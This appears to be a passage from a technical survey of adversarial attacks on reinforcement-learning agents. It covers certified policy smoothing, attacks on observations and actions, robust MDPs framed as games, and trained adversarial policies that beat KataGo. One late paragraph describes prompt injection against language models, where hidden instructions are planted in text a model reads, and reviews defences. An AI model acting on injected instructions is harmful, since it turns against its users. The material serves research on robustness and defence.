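Kumar and colleagues describe these methods as protection against attackers who don't adapt, but adapting doesn't help an attacker if no permitted perturbation can change the action at any state the agent reaches. If the proof of this fails at even one step, the attacker may be able to steer the agent into states that nobody checked, and the bound on the return no longer holds. A per-step limit also excludes an attacker who saves a larger perturbation for the decisive moment.

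Policy smoothing bounds only the total reward and lets individual actions change. It also works for continuous actions, such as the acceleration of a car, where even a tiny perturbation usually changes the action slightly. In tests on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on single rounds of Pong, the certified floors were higher than the scores that undefended agents earned under attack. The smoothed agents scored well above their floors when attacked, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the floors were too low or the attack was too weak.

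Longer tasks weaken the certificate. Kumar and colleagues obtained no useful lower bound for a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 goals. The formula covers tasks in which one perturbation spoils all later rewards, whereas losing a round of Pong has little effect on the next. Disturbing every round requires a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a budget of σ/2 for one round becomes 2.3σ for 21. With p = 0.95 in both cases, the certified probability drops from 0.87 to 0.26.

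The certificate also assumes that the environment is fixed, much as a robust MDP assumes that the observations are accurate. The analyst measures p in one environment, and if the transitions change after the test, p can change too. An analyst who has a lower bound on p that holds for every kernel in an uncertainty set could use that bound in the formula to cover changes in both observations and transitions.

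### Training for a higher certified return

Agents that use policy smoothing usually just train with the same noise that they will add later. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train them to score well on the certificate itself. Their method, CAMP, widens the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the second-best one. Let q₁ and q₂ be the expected values of these two actions under noise, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best action stays the same under any perturbation of length up to

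$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr]$$

This length is 0.29σ if the values are 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.64σ if they are 0.9 and 0.5. Widening the gap directly during training made the network overestimate the values of its actions. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network in the usual way, and the first learns to imitate the second network's choices while widening the gaps between its own action values.

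The largest improvement came in Cartpole, with agents that see the last five observations and use noise of σ = 0.4. For budgets from 0.2 to 1.0, CAMP doubled the certified return compared with training on noise alone. Certified returns also rose clearly in a driving simulator and more modestly in three Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most tasks. For Pong played in single rounds, it took 27.9 hours on a graphics processor instead of 12.7.

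The certificate formula limits the score that can be guaranteed, however the agent is trained. The highest score in Cartpole is 200, and Wang and colleagues base each certificate on 10,000 games. Even if an agent scored 200 in every game, the formula could certify a score of only about 148 at σ = 0.4 and a budget of 1.0.

For images, the budgets cover only very small changes. The Atari agents see frames of 84 by 84 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255, and σ is set to 12.75 or 25.5. Changing every pixel of one frame by a single grey level, which nobody would notice, uses a budget of 84. Even with the larger σ, that change lowers a certified probability of 0.95 to 0.05.

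CAMP did not make every action safe either. Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest gap between the two best actions over 10,000 games of Cartpole. It was 0 for agents trained on noise alone and at most about 0.0002 for CAMP agents, so at the worst moment a tiny perturbation could still change the action. The improvement in the certified return must come from making such moments rarer or less harmful.

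When Wang and colleagues attacked their agents, the returns stayed above the certified lower bounds. But they used the attack budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for the most damaging moments, so the true worst case could be well below the measured returns.

### A smaller set of attacks that does more damage

Most robust agents have no certificate, and their reported worst case is the lowest score that some trained attacker achieved. Liang and colleagues unintentionally provide a check on such scores. In a standard test, the attacker can add any perturbation up to size ε at each step. The linked attacker in their work must also keep each perturbation close to the previous one, usually within ε/5. Every linked attack is therefore also permitted in the standard test, so the true minimum score over linked attacks cannot be lower than the true minimum over all permitted attacks.

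The table shows average returns for WocaR-PPO, a version of the method that uses an extra network to estimate the worst-case return. WocaR-PPO trains without an attacker, so both tests use the same kind of agent. For each type of attack, Liang and colleagues report the strongest one they found.

| Robot | Observations, any attack | Observations, linked attack | Actions, any attack | Actions, linked attack |
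|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,570 | 2,298 | 2,943 | 2,673 |
| Walker2d | 2,715 | 2,562 | 3,269 | 2,860 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,225 | 4,136 | 3,840 | 4,018 |
| Ant | 3,145 | 3,046 | 3,345 | 3,260 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the linked attack did more damage than the strongest attack found in the larger set. The exception was the comparison for HalfCheetah's actions. The seven results could not have occurred if the search over the larger set had found the lowest possible return. On Hopper, the worst-case return under false observations is at most about 2,298, so a tester who relied on the standard attack would have overstated it by at least 272.

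Sampling error is too small to explain most of these differences, since the standard errors are between 10 and 37 and the gaps range from 85 to 409. Liang and colleagues trained ten agents per method and reported the one with the median result, so they may have chosen different agents for the two tests. The inference would still hold, because if linking the perturbations could not lower any agent's exact worst-case return, it could not lower the median either.

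The likely explanation is that the linked attacker is easier to train. It has fewer options to search at each step, and a steady push in one direction is an effective way to topple a walking robot. When Liang and colleagues loosened the link beyond a certain point, the attacks on WocaR-PPO became weaker, even though the attacker could still do everything it could before and more. Testing as many attackers as Andam and colleagues did makes missing a stronger attack less likely but can't rule it out.

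Liang and colleagues' training method, GRAD, builds up a collection of agents and a collection of attackers. In each round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing attackers and a new attacker against a mixture of the existing agents. It chooses the mixtures by solving the game between the two collections. Liang and colleagues prove that, for tasks of limited length with a finite number of actions, this process ends in an approximate equilibrium. At that point, no permitted attacker can lower the agents' return by more than a small amount.

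That would be a guarantee, but the proof requires every new attacker to be within a known distance of the best possible one. Deep reinforcement learning provides no such bound, and the misses of up to 409 in the table show how large the distance can be. The robots also have continuous actions, which the proof doesn't cover.

GRAD's test scores are nevertheless much better. On Humanoid, the most complex of the robots, it scored 2,864 under the strongest linked attack on observations, against 1,974 for WocaR-PPO. Its lead over ATLA, an older approach that trains one agent and one attacker in turn, is harder to interpret because GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while the ATLA agents trained for only 2 or 10 million.

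Training against tampering also gave limited protection when the physics changed. A GRAD agent scored 6,047 on the normal HalfCheetah robot, but only 1,369 after the testers restricted the range of one motor in the robot's back. Two versions of a method designed for altered transitions scored even lower, at 768 and 1,143.

### Defences for safety-trained controllers

Tests with random noise can be even more misleading than tests with a trained attacker. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested controllers trained to keep a safety cost low. The attacker altered observations but had no access to the controllers' networks. A run lasts up to 300 steps, and each step that violates a safety limit adds 1 to the run's cost. The table gives the average cost when the attacker could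 shift each coordinate of the observation by up to 0.10.

| Defence | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Training against reward-seeking attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Training against cost-seeking attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Training on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty on changes in output, basic version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
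| Penalty on changes in output, best version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

On CarCircle, the three controllers trained on disturbed observations looked safe under random noise, with costs between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the undefended controller. Under attack, their costs rose to between 65 and 72, so they violated the limit on more than a fifth of the steps. On DroneRun, the attack did more damage to these three controllers than to the undefended one.

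The penalty on changes in output, which goes back to Zhang and coauthors, worked better. On CarCircle, its best version kept the cost at 7.5 even when the attacker could use the controller's own network. Fan and colleagues caution that this protection can reduce performance on the task. On DroneRun, the return without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553. They excluded a third version of the penalty on that task because its return was close to zero.

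A safety margin also helped against small attacks. On CarRun, which limits both speed and position, some controllers trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly than the standard controller. Without an attack, they earned rewards between 721 and 794, compared with 853 for the standard controller. They violated no limits when the attacker could shift each coordinate by up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard controller. Like the robot that turns away early from the ledge, a slow car can make a small mistake without crossing the limit.

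These are test results for particular controllers and attacks, with 50 runs per test. Even if none of the 50 runs has a violation, the probability of a violation per run against the same attacker could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Fan and colleagues also tried to hinder the attacker by adding errors to recordings of safe driving that an attacker might learn from. This reduced the cost in some tests and raised it in others.

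### Limiting the attacker during training

An agent that trains against very strong attacks may learn nothing, because no action leads to a reward, but weak attacks don't prepare it for strong ones. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of the attack to the situation in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. Far from the bridge, the agent can recover even if its observations contain almost no information. On the bridge, the same attack makes the task impossible.

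The rule limits attacks so that an agent that adapts to them can still achieve a share α of the return that the worst attack would remove. Suppose the best achievable return from some state and action is 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst one. With α = 0.3, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4. A learned network estimates how strong the attack can be at each moment.

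The choice of α also affects how cautious the agent is. To a close approximation, it switches to a safer action if the worst-case gain exceeds α/(1−α) times the loss under normal conditions. With α = 0.3, a detour that loses 1 under normal conditions is worthwhile if it improves the worst case by more than 0.43. In a small grid world with uncertain transitions, ordinary robust value iteration never took the path to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

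Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α produce agents that withstand a wide range of attack strengths and perform well without an attack. These agents also did better than agents trained against attacks of fixed or randomly chosen strength. But the method excludes the strongest attacks by design, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee a minimum return against the full set of attacks. In the example with a best return of 10, the agent trains against attacks that allow a return of 4.4, but an attacker after training could hold it to 2 or less.

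## Opponents trained to exploit a fixed policy

An attacker who can't reach an agent's sensors can still affect it by acting in the same environment. A driver can brake in front of a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that appear in the market data a rival's trading program reads. Rectangular sets suit such opponents better than most physical causes, because an opponent can choose its behaviour separately in each state. But the guarantee still requires finding the worst opponent, and in large games training only approximates that search.

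### A robust MDP as a game

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In the two-player zero-sum version, both players see the current state and each choose an action. The two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, as well as a reward that one player wants to raise and the other wants to lower.

Suppose a delivery robot moves back and forth between doors A and B. Each door has a left lane and a right lane, and on every attempt a box blocks one of them. If the robot picks the free lane, it earns 1 and goes on to the other door. Otherwise it earns nothing and tries the same door again. The robot starts at A and always goes left at A and right at B. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

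If the boxes move because the floor tilts, they block the left lane with the same probability q at both doors, where q can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The robot then gets through A with probability 1−q and through B with probability q, and its return is (1−q)(1+18q). The lowest return is 3.08, at q = 0.8.

Now suppose a person pushes the boxes. A box lands in the lane the person aims for 80 percent of the time and in the other lane otherwise. By randomising which lane to aim for, the person can produce any q from 0.2 to 0.8, and can use a different q at each door. If the person aims left at A and right at B, the robot gets through each door with probability 0.2, so its return is 2.

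The robust Bellman equation gives 2 in both cases. This is too low for the tilting floor but exact for the person. In general, let τ(s,b) be the probability that the opponent picks action b in state s, and let G be the transition probabilities of the game. The agent then faces the kernel

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_b \tau(s,b)\,G(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

Since the opponent can choose τ freely in every state, these kernels form a convex s-rectangular set. If the reward also depends on b, the analyst can include b in the next state.

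Conversely, Grand-Clément turns a robust MDP with a convex, closed and bounded s-rectangular set into a game with simultaneous moves, in which the opponent acts at each state by choosing from that state's set. An sa-rectangular set gives a game in which the players take turns. In both games the players can remember each other's past choices, whereas the agent in a robust MDP sees only states and its own actions. This makes no difference for discounted returns, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on what they see at the current move. For long-run averages, optimal play in a simultaneous game may need the full history, so results about games can't be applied to robust MDPs as easily.

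### Opponents who can't choose freely

An opponent with limited information or resources may be unable to use every combination in the rectangular set. The table gives the robot's lowest return for the policy above and for one that tosses a coin at each door.

| What moves the boxes | Left at A, right at B | Coin at each door |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting floor, same q at both doors | 3.08 | 5.00 |
| Person who sees which door the robot is at | 2.00 | 5.00 |
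| Person who must push before learning which door | 3.08 | 5.00 |
| Person who sees the door but has only ten pushes per run | 3.05 | 5.00 |
| Person who sees both the door and the robot's choice of lane | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A person who must push before learning the robot's position can do no better than aim left every time. After a push aimed left, the robot is at A with probability 0.8, wherever it was before, so aiming left again is the best guess. Always aiming left has the same effect as a floor with q fixed at 0.8.

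In the fourth row, the boxes block each lane half the time unless the person pushes them. The person does the most damage by using all ten pushes at the start. The rectangular floor of 2 is valid but too low. Adding the number of remaining pushes to the state gives the exact figure, as with other budgets.

The state has to include anything else that restricts an opponent's next move. If the rival car's position and speed are missing from the state in a traffic model, for example, the worst case may include the car jumping from one lane to another.

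### Exploitability and self-play

The exploitability of a policy is how much the best possible opponent gains against it compared with optimal play on both sides. Write v* for the highest return the agent can guarantee and κ for the opponent's strategy. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\kappa}R(\pi,\kappa)$$

When the person sees only the door, v* is 5. The coin guarantees 5, and no policy can guarantee more, because the person can also aim at random. The robot that goes left at A and right at B therefore has an exploitability of 3.

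In a zero-sum equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. It maximizes the worst-case return over all opponents, and this minimum return is guaranteed even if the opponent knows the whole policy.

Programs for large games usually learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. Some idealised versions provably converge to an equilibrium, for example when each player repeatedly finds the best response to the other's average past behaviour. Practical training often responds to recent opponents instead, and this can cycle. The person aims at the lane the robot currently prefers, the robot switches lanes, the person follows, and so on. The robot's average behaviour may approach the coin-flip policy, but its latest policy always picks one lane and has an exploitability of 3.

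*GARIP* (2026) supports this account of cycling. Its experiments freeze policies after self-play and train a new opponent against each one. Keeping the policy close to a running average of past versions helped in games where training cycled. In a small piece-dropping game without cycles, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25 percent of the time against it.

For a game like Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, nobody can compute a policy's exploitability exactly, but a trained opponent gives a lower bound. If a game has no draws and players take each side equally often, two optimal players would each win 50 percent of games on average. An opponent that wins 97 percent of games against a fixed policy therefore shows that the policy's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

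### Simulated robots that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against frozen policies for two-player robot games. The frozen policies had learned by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, while each opponent trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent of that. Because the policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as it does when it attacks with false observations.

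In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stood up, yet it won 86 percent of the games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner:

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Trained blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Doesn't see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The trained blocker won because the runner reacted badly to seeing it. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, it changed the runner's observations without falsifying them, since it was actually lying on the ground in the position the runner observed.

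The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, a robot that falls loses at once, so the opponent couldn't lie down. The opponent did very well against one of three policies, which fell over in 88 percent of games. Against the other two, it won less often than the best normal opponent.

Training the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had originally. The second blocker won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had fixed the original weakness but left a different one.

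### A superhuman Go program

The robots played worse than humans would, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than any human.

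The trained opponent won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. It loses to amateurs, but it leads KataGo into positions with a ring of stones that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games when searching 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. Humans can also exploit the weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help.

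### Whether defences hold against new opponents

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original opponent soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47 percent of its games against an improved KataGo that used 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training the program to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They froze each program and trained new opponents against it. The last column compares the computing power used to train each opponent with that used to train the program it attacked.

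| Defence | Search steps per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
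| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

None of the defences stopped the new opponents. The figure in the transformer's row is large because the transformer had received relatively little training. Its losses still show that convolutional networks aren't the sole cause of the weakness. Most successful opponents used some form of ring. The opponent in the first row exploited a different weakness, which the added positions didn't address.

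The defences made attacks harder. The opponent that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program at 512 search steps won only 4 percent at 4,096. But the defence also weakened the program's normal play, and the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66 percent of games.

Defending against one known opponent took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or training against a population of strategies.

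*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several population methods in a two-player game by training a new opponent against each frozen policy. Policies from these methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but every policy eventually lost more than half its games to the new opponent, so none was close to an equilibrium. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) report opponents that damage fixed policies more than earlier attack methods did.

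### Why the trained opponents win

The trained opponents used only legal moves, so they were in the set of possible opponents from the start. A true equilibrium policy would still have achieved its guaranteed minimum win rate against them. The failure was in the search for the worst opponent. If a new opponent holds a policy's win rate below the value of the game, the policy isn't an equilibrium policy, but that result doesn't explain why training missed the weakness.

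One explanation is that the opponents behave unlike anything in the training games. Measurements partly support this, since the trained opponents produced very unusual activity inside the robots' networks. But unusual behaviour alone is rarely enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of the sumo and blocking games. They won between 30 and 50 percent of the time in a penalty shootout, so unfamiliarity alone may explain more of the losses there.

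*When Actions Disappear* (2026) makes a similar comparison in simplified poker and other games, where an adversary removes some of the agent's available actions. In the poker games, removing deliberately chosen actions did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as removing actions at random. In both sets of experiments, the worst results came from searching for a particular weakness.

In the Go experiments, KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen in training but still lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. A human who understands the ring can defend against all its variants in much the same way. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this failure to generalize, because a program that meets only opponents that choose moves the way it does has little incentive to explore such positions.

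Another explanation is that the defender stopped learning while the attacker continued. In the nine-round experiment, the side that had trained last usually won. But by the earlier theorem on reacting adversaries, a stationary equilibrium policy keeps its guaranteed minimum return even against an opponent who keeps learning, so freezing it does no harm. Freezing matters when the policy has an undiscovered weakness, because the attacker can keep searching and reuse whatever it finds.

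Language models face the same problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. *GPT-Red* reports that training attacker and defender models together made the defenders steadily more resistant to attacks they had not seen in training. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that an attacker can still adapt to whichever defence an operator deploys. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where the inputs to the model's tools could come from, instead of recognising malicious text. In a robust MDP, this is like removing some of the opponent's options, which raises the policy's guaranteed minimum return without requiring it to handle every attack.

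### Strong programs with rare weaknesses

Defenders of these programs can reply that a program can be strong on average and still have rare exploits. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups before their attack. Perfect play in Go is infeasible, so every program must have some weakness.

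This is a good argument for someone who expects ordinary opponents. Suppose a program wins 99 percent of games against them and 3 percent against anyone who knows an exploit. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, the program still wins 98.9 percent overall. But the share of opponents who know the exploit can change quickly once somebody publishes it, and the operator can't control that share.

KataGo's developer argued, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the Go experiments, that two of the apparently new attacks were still attacks on rings. There are many kinds of ring positions, and an attacker has little reason to look further after finding one that works. On this view, the repeated failures show one weakness that is hard to repair completely, not necessarily many unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that much more training on such positions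 could make KataGo impractically hard to exploit.

A defender might then settle for a lower limit on the training an attack needs, for example by claiming that no opponent can win half its games without a stated amount. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the minimum training needed for a successful attack. But experiments can only put an upper limit on that minimum. The 6 percent in the table is the training used by one successful attack, and another might succeed with less.

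They also suggest updating the policy during use, while attackers are still searching for a weakness, but none of their experiments tests this. Updating would also conflict with normal practice for safety-critical systems. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. A certificate for the frozen policy would no longer apply after an update, so the operator would need a new certificate for each version or a proof that covers the update rule.
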